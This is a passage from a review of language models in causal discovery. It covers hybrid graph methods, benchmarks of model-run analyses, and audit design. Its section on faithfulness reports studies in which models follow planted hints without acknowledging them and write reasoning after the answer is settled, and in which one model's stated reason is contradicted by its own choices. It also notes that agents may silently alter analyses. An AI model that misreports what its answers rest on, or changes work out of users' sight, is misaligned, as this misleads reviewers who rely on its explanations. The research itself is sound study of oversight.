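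*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compares the count with a baseline. The paper's software shuffles the variable names among the points of the graph. Each shuffled graph makes the same number of predictions, of the same complexity, but mostly about the wrong variables. If no more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do as well as the original, the original is significantly better than random. In many settings, neither graphs from experts nor graphs from algorithms met this standard.

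Shuffling also shows whether a graph is specific enough for this kind of test. Exercise, sleep and mood can be arranged in a chain in six ways, and two of them have sleep in the middle. A third of random guesses would therefore be equivalent to the original chain, so the chain can never be significantly better than random, though the partial correlation can still refute it.

A causal graph that fits the data better than random guesses may still be wrong. Engineers sometimes draw causal graphs of cloud software by reversing the arrows in a diagram of which program calls which, because a slow program delays the ones that call it. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) reports that such a graph seemed to fit better than random, but a test based on unusual events rejected it for several anomalies.

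### Combining a model's graph with data

Language models can suggest the direction of a causal connection when data leave it open. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, compared three algorithms with three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, on 26 published graphs. The algorithms found 80% of the true connections and the models found 60%. The models got the direction right for 96% of the connections they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms.

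Kitson and Constantinou then assigned each pair of variables probabilities for an arrow in each direction, an undirected connection and no connection, and averaged the probabilities from the two sources. The combined graph had a higher F1 than the better of the two sources on 22 of the 26 graphs, with an average gain of 0.056. It also had the correct direction for 210 of the 312 true arrows for which the algorithms had given the wrong direction or no clear direction.

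The directions of the arrows in such a graph may depend mainly on the model in exactly the cases where reviewers can't check them against observational data. Reviewers also need to check the connections, because 61% of the models' false arrows joined variables linked only by an indirect effect or a common cause. The simulated data had no hidden confounders, so the algorithms would probably do worse on real data.

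LLM-CR, a system described in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (November 2026), gives a reviewer more detail about each disagreement. GPT-4o first writes a set of rules, for example that age can affect a medical measurement but not the reverse. It then judges each possible arrow ten times, explaining each judgment, and checks the majority verdict against the rules. Separately, the greedy equivalence search (GES) algorithm builds a graph from the data.

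Arrows that appear in both graphs stay. Every other arrow is disputed and gets a score with three parts:

| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BIC gain | 0.40 | Whether the arrow improves the fit to the data enough to justify a more complex graph |
| HSIC gain | 0.25 | Whether the arrow explains a remaining relationship, including a non-linear one |
| Model's judgement | 0.35 | How often GPT-4o found the arrow plausible, and how consistent its explanations were |

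BIC stands for Bayesian information criterion, and HSIC stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Suppose both graphs for the survey of 500 people contain sleep → mood, but only one contains exercise → mood. That extra arrow improves the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 22. The penalty for adding it is about 3, so the BIC gain is about 19.

For the model's judgement, the software starts from the share of answers that support the arrow, *p*, and moves it towards 0.1 if the explanations differ in meaning:

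adjusted probability = 0.1 + *w* × (*p* − 0.1)

The weight *w* is 1 if all the explanations agree and 0 if they vary as much as possible. If eight of ten answers support the arrow and *w* = 1, the adjusted probability is 0.8. If *w* = 0.5, it falls to 0.45, so the same answers count slightly against the arrow.

The software standardises each part of an arrow's score across all the disputed arrows, adds up the weighted parts, and accepts the arrow if the total is above zero and the arrow doesn't create a loop. Standardising normally sets the average to zero, so a positive total only means that an arrow did better than the average disputed arrow. Some arrows will therefore score above zero and others below it, even if the disputed arrows are all wrong or all right.

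The final step reconsiders missing arrows that GPT-4o strongly supported. The table gives the average F1 over five runs.

| Subject | Data alone (GES) | Best rival method | LLM-CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Milk filtration | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gait | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

LLM-CR did best on four of the five subjects, but resolving the disputes did not always help. On milk filtration, GPT-4o's checked graph already had an F1 of 0.870. Resolving the disputes lowered this to 0.667, and restoring missing arrows raised it to 0.871, so the data added almost nothing overall.

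A reviewer can inspect GPT-4o's rules, its explanations and the three parts of each score. A high BIC gain with little support from GPT-4o suggests looking for a confounder, while strong support with a low BIC gain suggests that the arrow may be plausible but absent from these data. Checking is still necessary because, for cerebral palsy, the only one of the five subjects with real data, about a quarter of the arrows in LLM-CR's graph were wrong, although it found 26 of the 30 that clinical experts had drawn.

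The reviewer should also check the arrows that appear in both graphs. If free time makes people both exercise and read novels, the two will be correlated in the data. If GPT-4o also rates it plausible that exercise makes people read, the false arrow may appear in both graphs and receive no score. LLM-CR does not explicitly handle hidden confounders.

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model propose arrows, which some researchers oppose, but uses data to decide whether to accept them. The model proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and software accepts the change only if it improves the BIC score. The software logs each rejected change with the reason, so that the model doesn't repeat it. The log would also be useful to a reviewer, but the software clears it after each accepted change, so a developer would have to save a copy.

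On a 37-variable graph used in patient monitoring, Qwen3-32B made about 62 errors on its own, and the best version of CauScientist using that model made about 18. All four graphs in the test are old, and models may have memorised them. The data also included experiments on every variable. With purely observational data, the software would have no basis for correcting the reversed chain, mood → sleep → exercise, because BIC normally gives equivalent graphs the same score.

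### Real experiments and imagined ones

An experiment can distinguish between equivalent graphs. Suppose researchers improve people's sleep and measure exercise and mood. Under the chain exercise → sleep → mood, only mood changes. Under the reversed chain, only exercise changes. If sleep is a common cause of exercise and mood, both change. In the trials that Scott and colleagues pooled, improving sleep reduced depression, which is evidence against the reversed chain. Measuring exercise in such trials could help distinguish between the other two graphs.

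Random assignment also deals with hidden confounders, but only for the effects of the assigned variable. A trial that assigns people to exercise can show that exercise improves mood, but it can't show by itself that the improvement comes only through sleep, because stress could still affect both sleep and mood.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, propose asking a language model about imagined experiments. They first argue that fine-tuned and prompted models can't reliably choose between graphs based on a description of correlations. As the number of variables grows, the descriptions of two similar graphs become almost identical. A model that responds to overall similarity will then give both nearly the same score:

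difference in score ≤ *B* × *κ* × √(2*δ*)

*δ* measures how different the two inputs are to the model, *κ* limits the size of its internal representations, and *B* limits how strongly it can react to a difference. As *δ* approaches zero, the difference in score also approaches zero, unless *B* grows without limit.

The inequality is sound, but it may not describe modern language models. It assumes that training barely changes how a model represents its inputs, and Roy and Parbhoo don't show that this is true of the models they discuss. Their main example also wrongly treats a chain and a common-cause graph as distinguishable from observational data. The two are equivalent, so even a perfect statistician couldn't tell them apart from such data. The example therefore shows a limit of observational data rather than of language models.

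The A-CBO method has the model propose eight candidate graphs, which start with equal probability. A program works out what each graph predicts for every possible experiment and picks the most informative question, such as whether people's mood changes if someone sets how much they exercise. The model answers three times, and the program takes the majority answer. The program then multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph fits that answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, rescales the probabilities and picks another question.

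Suppose the candidates are the chain, the reversed chain and the common-cause graph, each with a probability of one third. Only the chain predicts that setting exercise changes mood. If the answer is yes, its probability rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 82%

This increase would be reasonable if the answer came from a well-run trial, but in A-CBO the answer comes from the language model. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge this, and argue that the answers are as good as experimental results if the model is right more than half the time. But in their tests the variables are only letters, and the model is told only which ones are correlated or independent. If those facts fit both a chain and a common cause, nothing in the prompt can show what an experiment would find. The program would then turn a guess into an 82% probability, and the model could repeat the same mistake when asked further questions.

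A-CBO did improve scores on Corr2Cause, the test with at most six variables. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, had an F1 of 0.34 when asked directly and 0.93 with A-CBO. Breaking the problem into smaller questions may explain much of the gain, since in the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini also did well on Corr2Cause when it followed a standard method without any imagined experiments.

Roy and Parbhoo also built a test using graphs with 7 to 24 variables. On the largest graphs, GLM-5.1 with A-CBO answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% for RoBERTa, a much smaller fine-tuned model. However, they say the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, so this test can't show that A-CBO finds causes in large graphs.

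### When a model runs the whole analysis

Even with a suitable causal graph and good data, a model can calculate the wrong thing. CausalVerify (Zhang et al., September 2026) tests models that choose a method, write the code and report an effect.

Suppose one city subsidises gym membership and a similar city does not. Average sleep rises from 6.5 to 7.0 hours in the first city and from 6.8 to 7.0 in the second. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the second city's change from the first city's, which gives an effect of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 hours. CausalVerify would check four layers of such an analysis:

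| Layer | What the model must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Method recognition | Choose difference-in-differences | It compares the two cities only after the subsidy |
| Design specification | Define the groups, dates and effect | It uses the wrong start date |
| Executable implementation | Write code that runs | The code crashes |
| Estimand recovery | Report the intended effect, 0.3 hours | It reports the first city's rise of 0.5 hours |

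A crash is obvious, but a reviewer could easily accept 0.5 hours. To detect such errors, Zhang and colleagues prepared 100 simulated datasets and calculated a reference estimate for each. A model's estimate fails if

|estimate − reference| / |reference| > 0.5

An answer of 0.5 hours fails because it differs from the reference by 67%. Seven models each analysed all 100 datasets. Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed, 40 because the estimate was too far from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

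| Model | Analyses that ran | Correct estimates | Failures among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 2% |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 8% |
| Kimi | 45 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 0% |

The 15.5% failure rate is therefore not typical of these models. Kimi accounts for 35 of the 66 failures, and without it the rate would be about 8%. Few of Gemini's analyses ran, partly because a limit on answer length cut off 55 of its 100 responses. Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring after collecting most of the results, which lowered the overall failure rate from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. The models ranked in the same order by correct estimates under the first and last versions of the scoring.

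The models' written conclusions were of little help in spotting a wrong estimate. They stated the right direction of the effect in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones, according to a simple keyword check. Agreement between models can also mislead a reviewer. In an earlier trial, models from two companies both returned an estimate of 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428.

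A second experiment tested how much a better design would help. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies and committed to a design for each before seeing any data. They then wrote code to analyse simulated data with the same structure. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. With a reference design and detailed instructions for carrying it out, they succeeded in 51.5%. Choosing the right design therefore matters a great deal, but nearly half the analyses failed even with one, some because of strict limits on answer length and permitted software.

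The size of the improvement is uncertain because Claude models helped to build the reference designs and also did best with them. Excluding the two Claude models tested, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. On the two newest studies, all of the improvement came from the Claude models.

A reviewer can test a model's code by running it on simulated data with a known effect. If the simulated subsidy adds 0.3 hours of sleep and the code returns 0.5, the analysis contains a mistake. If it returns 0.3, the calculation is probably sound, but the estimate from real data still depends on the assumption that sleep would have changed equally in both cities without the subsidy. Someone who knows the cities has to judge whether that assumption is plausible.

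## Does the displayed reasoning show what the model's answer rested on?

The displayed reasoning only partly shows what the model's answer rested on. The answer usually agrees with the graph or explanation displayed beside it, but often stays the same when researchers change that reasoning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a model answers that exercise improves mood because it improves sleep. The model may have repeated a familiar claim from its training text and added the part about sleep afterwards. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but a reviewer could still check it against trials and find it true. If a model instead relied on the mistaken claim that exercise affects a certain hormone, and gave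 that claim as its explanation, the explanation would be faithful but false. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test of written reasoning, makes the same distinction. It counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model followed it, and counts reasoning as unfaithful if it justifies an answer the model had already chosen.

A reviewer who can check every arrow in a causal graph against trials or data can mostly ignore faithfulness. Faithfulness matters when the displayed reasons are the only grounds for accepting the answer, as with a forecast about a policy that nobody has tried. It also matters when the same model will answer further questions, because the reviewer will expect those answers to follow from the same reasons. A reviewer who corrects the graph also needs to know whether the model's answer will change too.

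### Deleting an arrow

The basic test is to change one part of the displayed reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a model draws the causal graph exercise → sleep → mood and answers yes when asked whether exercise affects mood. The reviewer edits the graph, gives it back and asks again.

| Edit | Answer if it rests on the graph |
|---|---|
| Delete sleep → mood | No |
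| Delete sleep → mood and add exercise → mood | Yes |
| List the same arrows in a different order | Yes |

If the model still answers yes after the first edit, its answer was based at least partly on something other than the graph, probably its training text. The last edit is a control, since a model that changes its answer after any edit is not basing its answer on the graph's content.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning *sufficient* if it determines the answer and *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. The chain from exercise to mood is sufficient for a yes, but it isn't necessary if the model would answer yes without it.

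Sun and colleagues ran a closely similar experiment on Corr2Cause, the test that replaces real variables with letters. Qwen3.5-27B first wrote a graph and then answered from it, with the question's list of correlations and independences still available. In one full run, its answers agreed with its own valid graphs 98.7% of the time. On 192 questions, the researchers then replaced its graph with one that implied the opposite answer.

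| What the model saw | Changed to match the new graph | Changed when only the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Graph alone | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph and the original facts | 28.1% | 3.1% |

The model can read a graph, but when the prompt also included the facts, it mostly kept its old answer despite the new graph. That was reasonable, because the new graph contradicted the facts, but it makes the 98.7% agreement weak evidence that the answers depended on the graph. A question about exercise is more like the case in the second row, since the model can draw on its training text even if the prompt contains only a graph.

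### When a reviewer corrects the reasoning

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested edits in tasks where a fixed rule gives the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the grade is the total for the items marked true. The other tasks used fact-checking questions, database queries and step-by-step records of a program running. The 12 open-weight models had 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

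The researchers measured how often a model's answer matched its own checklist or record, and how often it matched both before and after an edit. The second rate was lower by an average of 18 to 24 percentage points on three of the four tasks, and by 7 points on database queries. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the first rate was 74% on the program records and the second was 16%, probably because the model could work out the result from the program itself.

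Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for reviewers, who mostly make corrections. But part of the difference may arise because the researchers could only correct records that the model had got wrong, and those records probably came from harder questions.

Instructing a model to trust the edited version above everything else had mixed effects. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Having software compute the answer worked much better, leaving a gap of less than 3 points in most cases. A tool for causal graphs could likewise use software instead of the model to compute the answer from the corrected graph, which would ensure that the answer follows from the graph.

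### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Editing the displayed reasoning can't reveal an influence that the reasoning never mentions. For example, if a user adds that a professor of sports medicine believes exercise works only through sleep, the model may agree because of the professor but explain its answer entirely in terms of physiology.

Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's displayed reasoning shows what its answer rested on. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

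Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. Opinions are the hints reviewers are most likely to give by accident, when they mention what they or their colleagues already think.

These rates depend on the method. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and probably a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging one. Classifying Young's data in a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

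Reasoning models write a long working text before their final answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is large enough that a reviewer checking for outside influences should read the working text if the tool displays it.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

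Models sometimes write out reasoning for an answer they have already reached. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once. For comparison, they had another model read the reasoning up to the same point and judge which answer it had reached.

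On questions that mostly need recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. "Does exercise improve sleep?" is closer to a recall question, so its displayed reasoning may have had little effect on the answer. The reasoning might matter more for an obscure causal question.

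Reading the text closely doesn't reliably show which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in maths solutions written by small Qwen3 models. At each step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised that share from about 52% to 94%, while a similar remark about the set-up did not change it. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

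In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and chose which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. The researchers had found the right answer by deleting each sentence and having the model continue. People were right 29% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

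In one problem, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that gave the distance. But deleting a sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that people can't predict how the text will continue, which is a less serious problem for a reviewer than misjudging what the final answer rests on.

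### Predicting the model's next answer

Explanations can be incomplete and still help a reviewer anticipate what the model will answer next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

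gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped.

Most of that help remained when the explanation came from a model of another family that had given the same answer, with a gain only 2 to 4 points lower. A sensible reason for an answer is apparently a fair guide to what most models will do. The 2 to 4 point difference is the evidence that models know something about their own decisions.

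For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said its reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

A reviewer can run the same kind of check without editing any reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. If the model's answer is that exercise improves mood only through sleep, the reviewer can ask about people who take up exercise and sleep no better, and the answer should be that their mood doesn't improve. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to propose a change to the question that would reverse their own answer. Their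 proposals worked about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size.

### Causal-Audit

Some systems try to make the answer depend on the displayed reasoning by design. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, describe one from July 2026 for questions about whether a change makes an outcome more or less likely. It has four stages:

1. The model picks out the cause and the outcome, and records words such as "less" and "not" separately.
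2. Starting from the cause, the model proposes up to three effects of each variable and marks each arrow as an increase or a decrease. It keeps the two variables most likely to lead to the outcome and repeats, up to four times.
3. Software lists the paths from cause to outcome. The model scores each arrow from 0 to 1 by considering whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect. A path's score is the product of its arrows' scores, and the software drops paths that score below 0.6 or contradict the question.
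4. Each remaining path counts towards "more" or "less" in proportion to its score, with a penalty if the model had to add a final arrow to reach the outcome.

The software then calculates its confidence in the result:

confidence = |*M* − *L*| / (*M* + *L*) × log(1 + number of paths)

*M* and *L* are the total weights for "more" and "less". If the confidence is above a threshold, the answer comes from the graph. Otherwise the model answers, given the question and the paths.

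Suppose one path runs from exercise through better sleep to better mood and scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Another runs through tiredness to worse mood and scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The confidence is only about 0.06, so the answer would probably be left to the model. If a reviewer deletes the arrow from sleep to mood, only the tiredness path remains, and the confidence in "less" rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the threshold is below that, the answer has to be "less". If it is higher, the model can still answer "more" from what it learned in training. Causal-Audit's design therefore guarantees that its answer depends on the graph only in some cases. Lan and colleagues did not test what happens when a reviewer deletes an arrow.

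The table compares each model's accuracy when asked directly with its accuracy using Causal-Audit.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.0% → 67.0% | 43.5% → 74.5% | 42.5% → 81.5% |
| Science | 56.1% → 67.9% | 31.1% → 65.1% | 44.3% → 60.4% |
| General | 68.0% → 79.0% | 72.0% → 87.0% | 66.0% → 79.0% |

Such large gains show that the procedure changes many answers, but not that the causal paths are responsible. Four of the direct scores are below 50%, worse than chance, which suggests that the models misread the questions. Nearly half the medical questions contain a negation, and the first stage of Causal-Audit handles negations separately. That stage alone might account for much of the gain. Rerunning the procedure with the first stage but without the graph could settle this. Lan and colleagues varied only the search settings, such as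 the maximum path length, and accuracy on the science questions with Llama stayed between 62% and 68%. All the scores in the table also come from the best of several attempts.

Another problem with the medical scores is that their answer key is based on association. It counts a symptom as making a disease "more" likely if the disease is more common among patients who have the symptom, but in most cases the disease causes the symptom.

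One of the paper's examples shows that a system can display its reasoning and reach the right answer but still be wrong about the causes. The question is whether having no fatigue, aches or discomfort makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The answer key gives "less", and Causal-Audit reaches the same answer because two of its three paths lead there. In the first, having no symptoms worsens a patient's health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. In the second, having no symptoms raises the risk of infection, and a higher risk of infection makes the disease less likely. The model's own audit scored the causal links it kept at about 0.9 to 1.0.

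A reviewer without medical training can see that the last arrow's effect is reversed. But if the reviewer corrected only that arrow, two of the three paths would favour "more", and the graph would give the wrong answer.

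## What should an audit record, and what should be left to people?

An audit should record where each causal claim came from, what tests and objections it has faced, and who accepted or rejected it and why. People should choose the assumptions, because data often can't show which ones are right. Researchers disagree about the rest of the work, especially whether a language model should propose arrows in a causal diagram at all.

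### Should a model propose arrows?

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest answer. It argues that agents, which are language models that can run software and carry out several steps of an analysis, may inspect data, look up background, explain methods and help with the report, but should not supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities, constraints or causal conclusions.

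Their main argument is about provenance. Suppose an algorithm infers a graph from a survey, and the software also feeds it a model's opinion that exercise improves sleep. If the finished graph has an arrow from exercise to sleep, nobody can tell from the graph whether the arrow reflects the survey, the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism. Smaller steps cause the same problem. An agent might drop a variable, forbid an arrow because of something it read, or add an arrowhead to an undirected line to make the graph easier to read. A user who doesn't know about the change will think the result came from the data.

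Zheng and colleagues set five criteria for an agent's role. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The agent's suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm | Its opinion about exercise and sleep appears beside the graph, not in it |
| Visibility | Data preparation, assumptions and methods are explicit | The user sees a proposal to drop people with no sleep score |
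| Traceability | Each result links to its data, settings, diagnostics and decisions | The arrow links to the survey and the test's threshold |
| Reversibility | Users can inspect or undo the agent's steps | The user restores the dropped people and runs the analysis again |
| User approval | Background knowledge becomes a constraint only if a person accepts it | The user confirms that Tuesday's mood can't affect Monday's exercise |

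Their online platform, causal-learn+, applies these criteria in six stages: data analysis, data preparation, choice of algorithm, expert knowledge, causal discovery and interpretation. Agents help with every stage except causal discovery, which only conventional algorithms carry out. The platform stores the agent's suggestions, the user's choices, the algorithm's settings, the diagnostics and the graphs separately.

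The paper's example is a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and nearly 20,000 respondents. An agent could point out reverse-worded statements and explain why the algorithm should allow for hidden variables. It should present any arrow in the graph from one statement to another as a hypothesis for psychologists to review. But the graph comes from an earlier study, and it is unclear whether the platform reduces mistakes, because Zheng and colleagues report no trial with users and list such evaluations as future work.

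In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a slightly looser rule. A model may suggest where an algorithm should start searching, which changes to try next and which arrow to remove to break a loop. Whether an arrow exists and which way it points must depend only on the data.

The boundary is hard to keep. In their own method, the model removes unlikely pairs of variables before the search begins. Unless the search can restore a removed pair, the model's filtering determines that the graph has no arrow between those two variables, and missing arrows are the strongest claims in a graph.

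Wu and colleagues argue that language models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable only from its direct causes. If a sentence says that rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully, the model still uses "rain" when it predicts "carefully". This describes how a model generates text, but it doesn't show what the model can work out. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, did well on Corr2Cause. Wu and colleagues' experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

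Their objection to using a model's opinions as prior knowledge is stronger. Some methods choose the graph with the highest total of two numbers:

score = fit to the data + bonus for agreeing with the model

Wu and colleagues object that the two numbers are on different scales, so either can outweigh the other. In the survey of 500 people from the section on data, the penalty for an extra arrow was about 3. A bonus of 5 would therefore keep an arrow that doesn't improve the fit at all. The penalty grows with the size of the survey but reaches 5 only at about 22,000 people.

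Adding the two numbers is valid under Bayes' rule if the bonus is the logarithm of the odds that the arrow exists. A bonus of 5 then means odds of about 150 to 1, which is justified only if the model's opinion deserves that much trust. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how far to trust it. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 general background text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of its wrong claims remained after the combined score was applied.

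### Letting data limit the model's influence

Other researchers accept that models make mistakes and try to limit the harm. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Guess2Graph, in which a model's guess only changes the order in which an algorithm runs its tests. The algorithm starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection when a test finds the pair independent. It first tests the connections that the model predicts are false.

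The order of the tests matters when there are few data. Suppose exercise and reading novels are connected only because free time affects both. If the algorithm removes that false connection early, it is less likely to test whether exercise and sleep are independent among people who read equally often. With a small sample, each extra test could wrongly remove the true connection between exercise and sleep.

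With enough data and no hidden confounders, the order stops mattering and the algorithm finds the right graph even if the guess was bad. With 100 measurements of 11 proteins from the Sachs data, guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 improved the better version of the method by 15%, which then beat the standard algorithms by about 10 percentage points. Claude may have seen the graph for these data in training. Simulated guesses that were worse than random lowered F1 by about 8%.

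Wu and colleagues' rule would allow this method. Zheng and colleagues' rule would not, because they don't let agents alter the search, and their concern about provenance applies here too. If the guess improved the graph, some connections are present or absent because of it. An auditor could find them by running the algorithm several times with the tests in random order and checking which connections change.

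Shan and Zhou (2026), in *PRCD-MAP*, use the data to decide how far to trust each of a model's claims. Their method is for measurements over time. It adjusts the odds of an arrow with a trust level *τ*:

adjusted odds = (model's odds)^*τ*

Suppose a model gives an arrow from exercise to mood a probability of 0.9. For effects without a time delay, the software then sets a penalty of 1.5 minus the adjusted probability, within fixed limits. A lower penalty makes the arrow easier to keep.

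| Trust level *τ* | Adjusted probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Trust in an arrow rises when the data support the model's claims about neighbouring arrows and falls when the data contradict those claims. If the model's claims are uninformative, trust falls to its minimum, and the result is the same as without the model. A language model's claims raised the chance of ranking a true arrow above a false one by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data.

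It would be useful for an audit to record the trust level and the scores that LLM-CR gives to disputed arrows. But data can also raise trust in a false claim if a hidden confounder makes it look right.

### A graph for every patient

Sometimes there are no data that could correct the model. The San Francisco hospital in Vossler and colleagues' study wanted to compare policies it had never tried. Each patient also had a different sequence of events, so there was no single causal graph for an algorithm to infer. Someone had to read the notes and draw the arrows for each patient, and there were too many patients for the staff to do this for all of them.

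The method, expert-guided g-computation, has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of the patient's stay, with an arrow wherever one event had to wait for another.
2. Change the times of the events that the policy would affect directly.
3. Predict the new times of all later events, including discharge, and compare the new length of stay with the real one.

One stroke patient needed a heart scan before going home. The doctors ordered it eight hours after admission, but the patient didn't have it until hour 72. To estimate the effect of prioritising such scans, the method moves the scan about two days earlier, which shortens the estimated stay by 42 hours. This saving depends on the arrow from the scan to the discharge decision. If the patient was waiting for something else, the earlier scan might save no time.

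GPT-5-mini drew 1,531 graphs, with an average of 14 events and 21 arrows. It first reasoned about each case in ordinary prose, then listed the events and their dependencies, and then converted them into a format that software can read. Each arrow came with a one-sentence reason and a quotation from the records. Software checked for loops, events with no path to discharge, and times that didn't match the records. The model had one chance to repair a faulty graph. Graphs that still failed were marked but kept in the analysis, and they supplied about 10% of the event times in a later test.

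The five experts reviewed 24 cases, 12 for each of two policies. The review interface showed them one question at a time, such as whether an event really had to wait for an earlier one. The experts kept more than 90% of the model's arrows, but they were correcting a finished graph and might have drawn a different one from scratch.

The experts also rarely agreed on which arrows were wrong. In eight of the cases, two experts reviewed the same graph. The published agreement rates imply that, of the 45 arrows both experts examined, they both kept 36, both deleted one and disagreed on eight. Overall agreement was 82%, but nearly all of it came from arrows that both kept. Seven of the eight disagreements were about whether an event before discharge had delayed it or had only happened first.

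Judgments about missing arrows depended even more on the reviewer, because a few experts added most of those arrows. When Vossler and colleagues left out one expert at a time, the model had drawn between 79% and 92% of the arrows the remaining experts wanted.

A few corrections can make a large difference. Most corrections did not change the estimated saving, but for the scan policy, the average estimates from the original and corrected graphs differed by 8.1 hours. The full analysis estimated that this policy would save 19.6 hours per eligible patient.

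This case shows a drawback of Zheng and colleagues' rule. Without the model's arrows, the hospital could have analysed only as many stays as its staff had time to map, but using them means that people have approved almost none of the arrows in the analysis. A reasonable compromise is to use the model's arrows but label them as unreviewed assumptions and report how the result changes when experts correct a random sample.

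### A record for one arrow

The table shows an invented audit record for the arrow from exercise to mood.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Exercise improves adults' mood directly, not only through sleep |
| Source | Proposed by the model, which cited one survey; the quotation is genuine, but the survey shows only an association |
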